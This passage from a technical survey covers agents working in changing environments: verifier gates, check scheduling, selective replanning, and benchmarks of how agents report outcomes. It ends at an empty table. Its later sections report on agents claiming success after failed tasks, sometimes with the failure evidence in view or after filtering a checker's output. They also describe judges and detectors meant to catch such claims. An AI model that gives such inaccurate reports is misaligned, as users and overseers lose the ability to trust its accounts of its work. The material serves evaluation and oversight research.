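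The scoring rule supports this explanation because one satisfying reading before the deadline is enough for success. A single read that tested the whole deletion condition in time should therefore have agreed with the verifier. The nine errors must come from reads that covered only part of the condition, came after the deadline, or caught a state that had changed again by the next poll. Partial coverage seems the most likely cause, but the published results can't confirm it. For a goal that spans several places, such as inviting ten people or deleting every copy of a file, the check has to cover all of them.

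### Holding back the report

Orzechowski and colleagues then reran the agents with a gate, a program that withholds the agent's report until the verifier confirms that the goal condition holds. An operator sets the condition and the deadline before the agent starts, so the agent doesn't write its own test. The verifier runs outside the agent's session and has read-only access.

If the deadline passes first, the gate uses the evidence to decide how to recover. When the agent never made a valid request for the right target, the gate reruns the agent with the target supplied. This happened with models that gave a site's readable name where the service needed an internal identifier, so the service accepted the call but moved nothing. When the agent made a valid request in time but the state is late, the gate waits and keeps polling. If both problems occurred, it does both. If the evidence is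 unclear, it escalates the case and checks once more. After three rounds or 120 seconds, the gate ends the task as unverified. The missed deadline stays on record even if the task later succeeds.

| | Placement | Delayed placement | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 56 | 56 | 50 |
| Ended with the condition verified | 56 | 53 | 50 |
| Verified only after a failed first attempt | 29 | 53 | Not given |
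| Ended as unverified | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Accepted, then contradicted by a later reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deletion column has 50 runs because the setup failed to produce two matching copies of the file in the other six. There were no contradictions among the 109 accepted placements or the 50 deletions, but the true contradiction rates could still be as high as 3.4% for placements and 7.1% for deletions (95% limits).

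The choice between waiting and running the agent again mattered. A gate that always waited could have completed at most 40 of the 56 ordinary placements and 39 of the 56 delayed ones, because waiting doesn't help when no transfer was requested. A gate that always reran the agent would have done so unnecessarily in 13 ordinary runs and 39 delayed ones.

The gate's diagnosis is less certain than its verdict. In 18 of 55 delayed runs, the agent's own mistake hid any sign of the delay. The gate identified the delay in all of the other 37. In 39 failures without a deliberately introduced fault, its diagnosis matched the researchers' blinded review 28 times. A wrong diagnosis wastes time but can't let a failure through, because the gate still tests the goal condition before it releases the report.

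The gate raised model spending by 5% to 17% on the two models with itemised bills. Eight ordinary placements with Claude Sonnet 5 cost $1.57 without the gate and $1.84 with it. All eight files reached the target with the gate, though some were late, while five arrived in time without it. These costs exclude the storage service. The verifier uses little compute because it is an ordinary program that never calls a model. Watching 100 tasks at once took about a third of one processor core.

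#### Telling the agent the condition

A simpler remedy is to tell the agent what the verifier will test. In a separate comparison on the placement task, 56 of the 112 runs used the original instructions. In the other 56, the agent also received the exact target, the goal condition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until it succeeded or ran out of time.

The extra information reduced total failures from 23 to 8. Transfers to the wrong target fell from 10 to none, and missing transfers fell from 11 to 5. The information did much less to make agents report the remaining failures accurately. Agents with the original instructions reported all 23 of their failures as complete, and agents with the full information still reported 6 of their 8 as complete. The two remedies therefore work best together, since the information prevents failures and the gate catches those that remain.

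#### One good reading is enough

The gate uses the "done by the deadline" reading of success, under which a task passes if a single observation before the deadline shows the required state. The state doesn't have to last, so the gate would accept the sales file that vanished at 40 seconds.

The later readings in the study partly make up for this, and none of them contradicted an accepted report. But the standard setup polls for at most 45 seconds, so the result is little evidence of whether the file is still there the next day. In the Incident-Arena stress test, a rule that accepts any single good reading could have led to the same mistake the agents made.

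A verifier that tests for "done and lasting" requires the condition to hold at every reading over the stated period, but it can still miss what happens between readings. If it polls every three seconds, it can miss a failure that someone fixes within two. Such a brief failure hardly matters for a stored file, but it could matter for a payment service.

### When a check is worth its cost

Monitoring for longer means more checks, and some of them aren't worth making. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, Boutilier (2000) worked out how to choose when to check and for how long in a plan whose steps each have a precondition that outside events can make false.

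His example is a drive from A to C by way of B. The road from B to C may become impassable, and the driver can pay to find out. Suppose the driver is at B. The expected value of the information is

$$\text{EVOI}(B)=\Pr(B)\cdot\bigl(v(\pi_B)-v(\pi_{\text{fail}})\bigr),$$

where $\Pr(B)$ is the probability that the road has failed by then, $v(\pi_B)$ is the value of the best detour from B, and $v(\pi_{\text{fail}})$ is the value of what the driver can still achieve after running into the blockage. The driver should check if this exceeds the price of checking.

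At the last of three steps in one of Boutilier's test problems, the best alternative is worth 4, recovering from a failure is worth 2, and checking lowers the value by 0.7. A check that is always right is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above $0.7/(4-2)=35\%$. If a failure were worth $-66$ instead, the same check would be worthwhile at any chance above 1%. A rare change can therefore justify a check before an action that is hard to undo, such as approving a final insurance payment, but not before one that the agent can easily correct.

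#### Early checks and late checks

The model also shows what an agent gives up by checking early or late. A driver who learns of the blockage at A may have a much better detour than one who learns of it at B. But a traffic jam may clear before the driver reaches it, and a clear road may become blocked. Boutilier's model covers both changes with one probability that a precondition fails by itself and another that it recovers. If the detour from B is nearly as good as the one from A, the driver should usually wait and check at B.

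The same applies to the meeting room. If the agent finds out on Monday that the room is no longer available, it can choose from many replacements, but five minutes before the meeting there may be none. An early check can't catch a later change, so a user who needs the room badly would want the agent to check both early and shortly before the meeting.

#### Unreliable readings

A check may also give the wrong answer, as a read from an outdated copy does. In the same test problem, a precondition has a 1% chance of failing at each step. A check wrongly reports a failure in 10% of cases where the precondition holds, and misses 30% of real failures. If the check reports a failure after the first step, the probability that the precondition has really failed is

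$$\frac{0.01\times0.7}{0.01\times0.7+0.99\times0.1}\approx 6.6\%.$$

The precondition still holds in more than nine cases out of ten, so abandoning the plan would usually be a mistake. When failures are rare and readings are unreliable, an agent that gets one bad reading should check again, preferably from a different source, because rereading the same outdated copy would repeat the error.

#### Why nobody computes the exact answer

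The best moment to check one precondition depends on how the agent plans to check the others. With $n$ preconditions there are $2^n$ possible states, and at the first step the agent can choose any of $2^n$ sets of preconditions to check. Boutilier's computer took 2.7 hours to solve one easy three-step problem exactly, and he stopped the computation for another after 21 hours.

His shortcut is to solve a separate problem for each precondition, as if nothing else could fail. The agent then makes every check that any of the solutions calls for, and abandons the plan if any of them calls for that. The shortcut took under six seconds on the easy problem and about four hours for a plan with 400 steps. On the problem with a known exact answer, it came within 5% of the best achievable value on average and within 17% at worst. When every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, the agent made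 the best decision every time.

The shortcut assumes that preconditions fail independently, but one outage can take down both a calendar and a mail system. It also requires probabilities and values that an office agent rarely has. Rough estimates may still be enough to identify checks that are clearly worth making or clearly not.

### How often to check

If the result has to last, the agent or verifier needs an interval between checks. The calculation that follows is an illustration and not a result from an experiment. It starts from a formula in *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019), a study of machine maintenance. If inspections are $\tau$ minutes apart and $f(t)$ is the probability density of a failure at time $t$ after the last one, the expected undetected downtime per interval is

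$$E[\rho]=\int_0^{\tau}(\tau-t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose a finished task reverts at a constant rate of $r$ per minute, and $r\tau$ is small. Then $f(t)$ is close to $r$, and the integral is about $r\tau^2/2$. In other words, a reversion happens with probability $r\tau$ and goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. If a check costs $c$ and each undetected minute costs $L$, the cost per minute is

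$$C(\tau)\approx\frac{c}{\tau}+\frac{rL\tau}{2}.$$

The first term falls as checks become rarer, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

$$\tau^*\approx\sqrt{\frac{2c}{rL}}.$$

With $r=0.01$ (one reversion every 100 minutes on average), $c=1$ and $L=50$, the best interval is $\sqrt{2/0.5}=2$ minutes. Other intervals compare as follows:

| Minutes between checks | Cost of checks per minute | Cost of undetected reversions per minute | Total |
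|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

Checking at half or twice the best interval raises the cost by only 25%, so rough estimates of the inputs are good enough. Because the formula takes a square root, dividing the reversion rate by four only doubles the best interval. If an ordinary program does the checking at a hundredth of the price, the best interval drops from two minutes to 12 seconds.

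An agent can use the same numbers to decide when to stop checking. Suppose two minutes have passed since the last check, and $x$ minutes remain until the result no longer matters. There is a 2% chance that the state has reverted, and discovering a reversion now would save $50x$. The expected saving is therefore $x$, so when less than a minute remains, another check costs more than it saves on average.

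The formula assumes that checks are accurate, that somebody restores the state as soon as a check finds a problem, and that reversions are equally likely at any time. The last assumption is often false. A provisional room hold lapses only at 17:00, so one check shortly before then is more useful than evenly spaced checks. A repair is most likely to be undone when the service restarts. The formula also doesn't help when something keeps undoing the repair, as in the stress test. More frequent checks would reveal the reversions sooner, but the agent has to remove their cause or report that it can't.

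### Paying less for the wait

For a language-model agent, the price of a check can rise as it waits. Each check adds text to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation again at the next one. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, describe the cost of $n$ checks as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c+ih)=nc+\frac{h\,n(n+1)}{2},$$

where $h$ is the extra cost of carrying one more check in the history. Over a long wait, the second term dominates, and doubling the wait roughly quadruples the cost.

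They simulated a job that an agent had to wait for, using one small model. The agent could check every 15 simulated minutes with its full history, or check on the same schedule while seeing only the current status. Alternatively, an ordinary script could watch the job and call the agent once, at the end. They also simulated the design of their own product, a shared task board. The agent leaves itself a note on the board and stops, and a separate agent, run on the same small model, wakes it when the job finishes. The table gives the average number of tokens per task:

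| Method | 10-minute job | 4-hour job | 24-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checks, full history | 273 | 6,169 | 152,025 |
| Agent checks, current status only | 198 | 2,089 | 11,881 |
| Script watches | 203 | 202 | 212 |
| Task board | 915 | 947 | 923 |

For the longest job, an agent that checked with its full history used about 700 times as many tokens as one that left the monitoring to a script. Hunt and colleagues work for the company that makes the board, and they acknowledge that the script used fewer tokens throughout. The task was trivial, so the exact ratios won't carry over to other work, but rereading a growing history will still use more and more tokens.

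#### Sleeping and watching

Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, measured the same trade-off on 100 tasks in simulated web applications, such as telling the user when a share price reaches $500. One version of the agent had a "sleep" tool, which pauses it for a chosen time. The other had a "wait for" tool, to which the agent describes an event in words. This tool compares the page's text with an earlier copy every second, and asks the model about it only when something new appears. These are the results for GPT-5.4, with cost and reaction time as medians:

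| | Sleep, up to 10 minutes | Wait for, up to 10 minutes | Sleep, up to 40 minutes | Wait for, up to 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68% | 75% | 56% | 69% |
| Cost | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Reaction time | 42.3 s | 51.7 s | 38.9 s | 54.8 s |

On the longer tasks, the sleeping agent reacted about 16 seconds sooner and cost almost ten times as much. Few users would pay four dollars to get a reaction 16 seconds sooner, but the agents had no instructions on how to weigh cost against speed. Across the benchmark, agents with the sleep tool tended to pause for only five to ten seconds, or not at all.

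"Wait for" uses fewer resources than "sleep", but GPT-5.4 did worse with it on the shorter tasks that required the agent to do something during the wait, such as opening conversations to look for an attachment. It completed 50% of these tasks with "wait for" and 60% with "sleep". A likely reason is that "wait for" watches one page, while the evidence appears on another.

The sleeping agent also often ended the task before the event had happened, which caused most of its failures on the 40-minute tasks. The benchmark includes 20 tasks in which the event never happens and the agent should watch until the time runs out. On the shorter version of these, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 95% with "wait for" and 70% with "sleep". Some of its closing messages were accurate, for instance that it had checked the chats and found no mention of the user, but the task was incomplete because the user had asked it to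 keep watching. A request to monitor something needs an explicit end time, which the software around the agent can enforce more reliably than the model can.

#### When the wake-up never comes

If an agent relies on something else to wake it and that fails, the agent would wait indefinitely and the user would hear nothing. Hunt and colleagues tested whether a model could match a finished job to the agent waiting for it, using descriptions in ordinary language. The model never woke the wrong agent, but it missed 9 of 250 cases in which it should have woken one.

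An occasional check by the agent itself limits the delay if a wake-up is missed. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent that schedules its own wake-ups. The instructions discourage waking every 60 seconds during a software build that takes about eight minutes. If the surrounding software will wake the agent anyway, they call for one long fallback instead of polling at short intervals. With an hourly fallback, a missed wake-up delays the task by at most an hour.

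## Deciding what to redo, what to keep and what to report

When a check shows that the goal no longer holds, the agent has to decide which of its finished steps are still valid. It may send the team a second invitation if it starts over, or send lunch to a room that another team is using if it carries on from its last step.

### Working backwards from the goal

Agents can make this decision with goal regression, a method from automated planning. The agent starts from the goal and works backwards through its plan, finding the facts that must hold before each step for the rest of the plan to succeed. It then compares these facts with the authoritative state and resumes from the latest step whose required facts all hold.

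Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, define regression for plans in which every action $a$ has preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, makes some facts true, $\text{add}(a)$, and makes others false, $\text{del}(a)$. An action can serve a set of goal facts $g$ if it makes at least one of them true and none of them false. In the standard form of the rule, the facts that must hold before the action are

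$$R(g,a)=\bigl(g\setminus\text{add}(a)\bigr)\cup\text{pre}(a).$$

In other words, the agent crosses off what the action will supply and adds what the action needs.

Suppose the user also wants the team to have an agenda and lunch at the meeting. The agent plans to book room A, share the agenda, send invitations that name room A, and order lunch for room A. The invitations and the lunch order both require the team to have the room, while the agenda requires nothing. Applying the rule from the last step to the first gives these conditions:

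| Point in the plan | What must hold for the rest to work |
|---|---|
| Nothing left to do | The team has room A and the agenda, the invitations name room A, and lunch is due in room A |
| Before ordering lunch | The team has room A and the agenda, and the invitations name room A |
| Before sending the invitations | The team has room A and the agenda |
| Before sharing the agenda | The team has room A |
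| Before booking | Room A is free |

The agent checks the table from the top down and resumes at the first row whose facts all hold. If the top row holds, no work remains, even if somebody else did part of it.

Now suppose the agent completes all four steps and the manager then gives room A to another team. The user's team no longer has the room and the room isn't free, so no row matches and the agent needs a new plan. If the other team then cancels, room A becomes free and the bottom row matches. The agent can resume at the booking step, but following the old plan from there would send the invitations and order lunch a second time, although both are already in place. To avoid repeating those steps, the agent has to know what each one was for.

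### Which finished steps depended on the room

Planners record this in causal links. A causal link, as Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, define it, names the action that produces a fact, the fact itself, and the later action that needs it. The four-step plan has six links, counting the goal as a final action:

| Action that produces the fact | Fact | What needs it |
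|---|---|---|
| Book room A | The team has room A | Sending the invitations |
| Book room A | The team has room A | Ordering lunch |
| Book room A | The team has room A | The goal |
| Share the agenda | The team has the agenda | The goal |
| Send the invitations | The invitations name room A | The goal |
| Order lunch | Lunch is due in room A | The goal |

Borrajo and Veloso use the links to shorten a plan when a fact becomes true early. Their program removes the links that would have supplied the fact. An action with no links left has no purpose, so the program drops it, along with any earlier action that only supported it. In their example, a robot has to collect two objects from different rooms. For each object, it goes to the room, prepares the object and grasps it, which makes six steps in total. After the first step, someone hands the robot the second object. The program drops the steps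 for grasping and preparing that object, and then the trip to its room, which leaves two steps instead of five. By the same reasoning, if room A becomes free again, the agent can drop the invitations and the lunch order and only has to book the room.

If the agent has to move the meeting to room B, it can use the links to find which finished work to inspect. The invitations and the lunch order depended on the lost reservation, and both now name the wrong room. The agenda didn't depend on the reservation, so the agent should leave it unchanged. After booking room B, the agent should correct the existing invitations and change the delivery address. A planner would choose these corrections over sending new invitations and placing a new order only if the goal condition rules out duplicates.

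A finished step can still be valid when it is linked to a fact that no longer holds. The agent needed a working login to send the invitations, for example, but they remain valid after the login expires. They need correcting here because they name room A. The agent can therefore use the links to find steps that may need redoing, then use the goal condition to decide whether to redo them.

A monitoring program can also use the links to select what to watch. It should keep checking whether the team still has room A, but it can ignore a new note about the projector.

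#### How often a plan can resume

Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, measured how often regression makes replanning unnecessary. They extended regression to problems with axioms, which are rules that derive one fact, such as whether a lift can reach a floor, from others. In simulations of eight kinds of planning problem, they changed one fact at a random step and checked whether the new state matched any of the stored conditions. They repeated this 10,000 times for each problem and configuration.

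Across eight kinds of problem, the old plan could resume in 0.25% to 72% of trials on the smallest problem of each kind and in 0.2% to 48% on the largest. The rate exceeded half for only two kinds, and only on their smallest problems. A random change can also affect a fact the plan no longer needs, which makes recovery easy. The method is therefore a quick first check before replanning, and some problems will need a new plan nearly every time.

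Borrajo and Veloso compared their repairs with replanning after every unexpected change. The repaired plans were often slightly longer. In the largest version of the robot task, when helpful changes were rare, the robot took 110 actions with repair and 103 with replanning. But repair required much less planning, and only the replanning program reached the time limits.

### What a language-model agent lacks

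Goal regression needs an explicit plan, a complete list of what each action requires and changes, and a full view of the current state. A language-model agent usually has none of these. Its tools are described in ordinary language, and the descriptions rarely include dependencies between actions, such as an invitation that depends on a room reservation. The agent sees only what the tools returned, and some of that may be out of date.

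*Regression with respect to sensing actions and partial states* (2004) extends the method to states that the agent knows only in part and to actions that gather information. Someone still has to describe the actions formally. The resulting plan has branches. For example, the agent reads the calendar, then sends the invitations if the team still has the room or looks for another room if it doesn't.

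Even a system with a formal planner may not connect the planner to what happens during the run. In *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025), a planner produces the steps, Python functions carry them out, and after each action a yes-or-no test checks whether the action had its expected effect. If an action fails, the system makes a new plan, but the monitor doesn't translate what it finds back into the planner's facts. Such a test would pass when the agent books the room, but it wouldn't link the later loss of the room to the invitations and the lunch order.

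As a practical substitute, the software around the agent can record which fact each finished step relied on and where to read that fact. The StateMem system from Fan and colleagues keeps similar links between facts, but it only answers questions. Repairing finished work is harder because a mistake can, for example, send people a second invitation.

### Testing selective repair

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how language-model agents choose what to redo. A main agent hands parts of a task to subagents that work in parallel, and keeps working until they report. By then, the main agent may have made decisions or written files. The new report may invalidate that work, repeat something the main agent already has, or describe an old version.

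The 200 tasks come from five existing benchmarks, including Gaia2 and SWE-bench. A controller holds back each report until the main agent reaches a chosen point, such as creating a particular file, so that different agents face similar situations. If the agent doesn't reach that point within a time limit, the controller releases the report anyway.

Each task has a contract, hidden from the agent, for one important report. The contract lists what the agent must change, what valid work it must preserve, what it must avoid, what it must verify again, and what must be true at the end. It doesn't prescribe an order of actions. Nine models attempted every task three times, and their average scores varied widely across the eight kinds of situation:

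| Situation | Example | What the agent should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate report | A message that work on a scheduling app is complete arrives twice | Avoid repeating any work | 8.6 |
| Failed subagent | A delivery subagent declines its part of a restaurant order | Reassign that part and keep the other routes | 12.2 |
| Partial, then complete | Single columns arrive before the full merge of two spreadsheets | Treat the early data as provisional | 21.3 |
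| Late but authoritative | The details of an invoice arrive after the agent has checked the summary table | Correct the record | 29.1 |
| Conflicting reports | New evidence about a slow database arrives after the agent has ranked the causes | Revise the ranking on the evidence | 31.2 |
| Outdated report | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a new agreement at $42 | Keep the new agreement | 40.2 |
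| Wider scope | An audio file arrives after the agent has planned to add it to one slide | Make it play across the slides | 57.5 |
| Delayed critical report | A key diagnosis is late and fewer subagents can run | Weigh waiting against cancelling | 60.7 |

#### How the score works

The Dynamic Replanning Score (DRS) gives equal weight to how the agent responded and what it achieved. Let $P_i$ be the average score on the parts of contract $i$ that concern the response: change, preserve, avoid and re-verify. If a part doesn't apply, the average leaves it out. Let $Q_i$ be the score for the final outcome. For a run with $n$ scored reports,

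$$\text{DRS}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2},$$

and $n=1$ in every task here.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal when a late report added requirements for efficiency, speed and memory use. The agent included them (change: 1) and kept the original research goals (preserve: 1), but never properly checked the revised proposal (re-verify: 0). The contract prohibited nothing, so "avoid" didn't apply. The final proposal met all the requirements, so $Q=1$. The score is

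$$100\times\frac{\frac{1+1+0}{3}+1}{2}\approx 83.3.$$

This run would have earned full marks on a test of the final document alone. It lost points because the agent did not make sure the proposal was right.

#### Results

Overall scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash High to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. The contracts were achievable, since scripted solutions written for each report scored between 96.4 and 98.8. Zeng and colleagues also replayed continuations that three of the models had generated without seeing the report. These still scored above zero, between 3.7 and 16.1, because an agent that changes nothing can preserve valid work and avoid prohibited actions. With the report, the same three models scored between 19.2 and 39.7, so they did respond to the new information, but far from fully.

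An agent that ends its run before the important report arrives scores zero, and the published averages don't separate these runs from runs where the agent responded badly. The low score for duplicate reports may partly reflect agents that finished early. The tasks also differ between situations, so the table doesn't show that duplicates are harder to handle than conflicting evidence.

Zeng and colleagues also ran every task with all the reports delivered together, after the last subagent had finished. The average completion rate was 29.7% this way and 26.0% when reports arrived one at a time, during the work. All nine models did worse when reports arrived during the work, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points, and eight used more tokens. The subagents ran separately for each arrangement, so their reports weren't identical.

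Some runs illustrate how agents may lose tasks in this way. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while one set of plans was still in a subagent's workspace, which ended the run and cancelled the delivery. In a task to recover a damaged database, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 opened the database before decoding its encrypted log, then filled in the missing records from assumptions. Both left one value at 100 when it should have been 150. With batched delivery, both read the log first and succeeded.

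### Why overreacting is also an error

An agent that redoes everything after any change will seldom rely on stale information, but it can discard work it has already verified, use up time the rest of the task needs, and repeat actions that affect other people. It may also overwrite a collaborator's valid edits.

A made-up contract for the reassigned room shows how Zeng and colleagues' formula treats this error. Suppose one agent ignores the loss of room A. Another discards all its work, books room B, writes a new agenda, sends new invitations and places a second lunch order. A third corrects only the work that depended on room A.

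| Part of the contract | Requirement | Ignores the change | Starts again | Repairs selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Get another room and tell the team and the caterer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preserve | Keep the agenda and the team's comments on it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoid | Make no second lunch order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Re-verify | Reread room B's calendar | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome | One room, one correct invitation each, one lunch | 0 | 0 | 1 |
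| DRS | | 25 | 25 | 100 |

Ignoring the change gets the same score as starting again, but the harm can differ. The user would probably rather have two lunches than no room. Repeating a payment or deletion, however, can be worse than doing nothing, so how cautious the agent should be depends on the task.

Telling agents to reconsider everything didn't help much either. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues instructed three models to rebuild the remaining plan after every report while keeping completed work:

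| Model | DRS without the instruction | DRS with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.1 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 19.2 | 21.9 |

When the agents were instructed to replan, scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points and the number of model calls rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. The researchers don't report whether the agents followed the instruction. The gain may be small because the agents didn't really rebuild their plans, or because their new plans repeated the old mistakes. Either way, an instruction to replan doesn't specify which work the new information affects. An agent can use causal links to find that work, at least where someone has recorded the dependencies.

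### Four kinds of report

After the repair, or after deciding that it can't make one, the agent has to tell the user where things stand. Its evidence can support four different reports:

| Report | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Done | A reading in which the whole goal condition holds | "You have room B, and the invitations and lunch order name it. I checked at 16:05." |
| Done, but since changed | An earlier reading in which the condition held and a later one in which it doesn't | "I booked room A on Monday, but another team now has it. You currently have no room." |
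| Not done | A reading in which the condition doesn't hold, with the reason the agent stopped | "Every room for ten is taken on Thursday, so I haven't invited anyone." |
| Unable to confirm | No reading that settles the question | "The mail system timed out, and I can't see whether the invitations went out." |

The user learns more from "done, but since changed" than from "not done". It shows that the agent's first report was true when the agent made it, and that the user now has to correct anything they may have told people about room A after that report.

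"Unable to confirm" corresponds to a verifier's undetermined verdict. This report is most useful if the agent adds how to find out, such as by checking the Sent folder. If a task has several parts, the agent may need to report on each separately, because the room can be ready while it is still uncertain whether the invitations were sent.

An agent that falsely reports success may have seen a reading that briefly supported the claim, as in the Incident-Arena stress test, or it may have had no supporting reading at all. Accurate reporting is therefore a separate skill from completing the task, and researchers have begun to measure it.

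### How often agents report success falsely

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service conversations by eight families of recent models on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents change flights, process returns and fix phone problems. A program had already identified 1,730 failed runs by comparing the final database with the correct one. Advani sorted these by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure.

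| Area | Failed runs | Claimed success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs, not of all runs. Across all conversations, agents failed in about 18%, and in about 6% they failed but claimed success. A human check of 200 messages matched the sorting in 91.5% of cases. But "honest failure" includes messages that end in a question such as "shall I proceed?", where the agent doesn't really admit anything.

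The rate in telecom may be low because the simulated customer can check and change the phone, which makes it hard for an agent to claim it restored a connection when the customer can see that there isn't one. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only area where the customer can do this and it also differs from the others in other ways. The rate also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended in its written reasoning to infer that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

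To avoid relying on agents' wording, Advani used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as shopping and payments, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a record. The models were older, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani excluded runs with no record and two agent designs that always wrote "success", so the figure applies only to AppWorld runs in which the agent could report failure and recorded an answer.

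#### Reports by coding agents

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They took one report from each of a number of randomly chosen sessions and compared its claims with the agent's records up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

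The 37% isn't comparable with Advani's figures because "unfaithful" covers more than false success. A claim is unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't fully support it, so some unfaithful claims may be true. A report can also contain an unfaithful detail about a task that succeeded. The conversations came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

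To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They classified 339 such claims, a few of them in more than one category:

| Problem | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Overstating what the work achieved | 69.3% |
| Misreporting a number, an action or a check | 13.3% |
| Giving an unsupported explanation | 12.4% |
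| Crediting a result to the wrong file, version or source | 8.3% |

Some of the overstated claims came alongside real work. In one case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but sent the result to the wrong branch. Users sent a median of three further messages to sort out a challenged claim. These are only the cases that users noticed, so they may underrepresent mistakes that are hard to spot.

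### Failures in view and failures nobody looked for

A false report can come from an agent that had evidence of the failure or from one that never looked for any, and the two cases need different remedies. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, gives a simple example of the first case, in which an email tool returns an error and the agent tells the user that it sent the email. Most of the runs in that benchmark are synthetic, so it can't show how common this is. But some agents in the file-placement experiment by Orzechowski and colleagues also reported success after they had checked the target and found nothing there.

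Neither Advani nor Yang and colleagues count the two kinds separately, although their cases include both. Five examples from Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference:

| What the agent reported | What its records contained | Evidence of the problem in view? |
|---|---|---|
| The list of open tasks had grown from 6 to 14 | Six old tasks and four that it had just added | Yes |
| The new version was "deployed and healthy" | A health check that named an older version | Yes |
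| A code checker found everything "all clean" | Output filtered down to a line saying that the check had run | No, the agent had filtered out the details |
| A plugin "should start normally" | A quick test with a stand-in for the real program | No, the agent hadn't tried the real program |
| A setting would now return all results | An edit to a default that the user's page overrode | No sign that the agent had checked the page |

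The AppWorld runs suggest that running into a visible problem makes agents more likely to admit failure. Agents that falsely claimed success tended to make many calls that read data and few that changed anything. Agents that admitted failure had more often attempted the same change repeatedly, such as placing an order two or three times, which suggests that they had run into a problem. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. A small, informal experiment with browser agents suggests the same pattern. One of the two models tested usually reported when its login session ended partway through the task, but neither admitted any of the subtler failures in undisturbed runs.

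If this pattern is general, silent changes are the most likely to end in a false success, because they cause no error message. The closest case to a mid-run change in Yang and colleagues' study fits this pattern. An agent reported that its finished fix was "already on" a pull request, a set of proposed code changes. The project had accepted that pull request more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the accepted version didn't contain it. The agent's upload had worked with no sign of a problem.

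### Checking the report before the user reads it

Failures that show in the agent's records should be easier to catch, since another program can compare the agent's report with those records. Advani's results show that such a check can still miss them. Five language models read τ²-bench conversations and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Advani measured how often a judge was more suspicious of a randomly chosen false claim of success than of a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give 50%. The best judge scored 64%, and giving it the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages.

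A simple classifier trained on the wording of earlier runs did better, scoring about 83% on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, although half of its flags were wrong. The best judge caught 13%. The classifier learns the typical wording of false reports in one setting, so it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

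Checking each claim separately seems to work better than judging the whole run. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that lists the claims in a report and looks for evidence of each in the agent's records. On 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The comparison can't show which part of the detector made the difference, and it treats the researchers' own annotations as the correct answers.

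An agent could satisfy such a detector by claiming almost nothing, so Yang and colleagues argue that evaluators should also penalise excessive hedging. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a help text in seven places but had left out one button. A good way for the agent to correct this is to keep its claims about the other places and mention the button it left out. Withdrawing the whole claim would hide progress from the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent should report what it tested, under which conditions, and what remains unchecked.

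A detector that reads only the agent's records can't find a change the agent never saw. If the manager reassigns room A after the agent last checks its calendar, the report "you have room A" still matches all the agent's records, so the detector will pass it. Catching the error requires checking the calendar again.

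## Building a test in which the world changes

An evaluator can find out whether an agent checks the calendar again by giving room A to another team while the agent works. If the agent then reports "you have room A", the obvious explanation is that it didn't check. A fault in the test can produce the same result, though, so the evaluator has to rule out five faults before blaming the agent:

| Fault | In the room test | Evidence that rules it out |
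|---|---|---|
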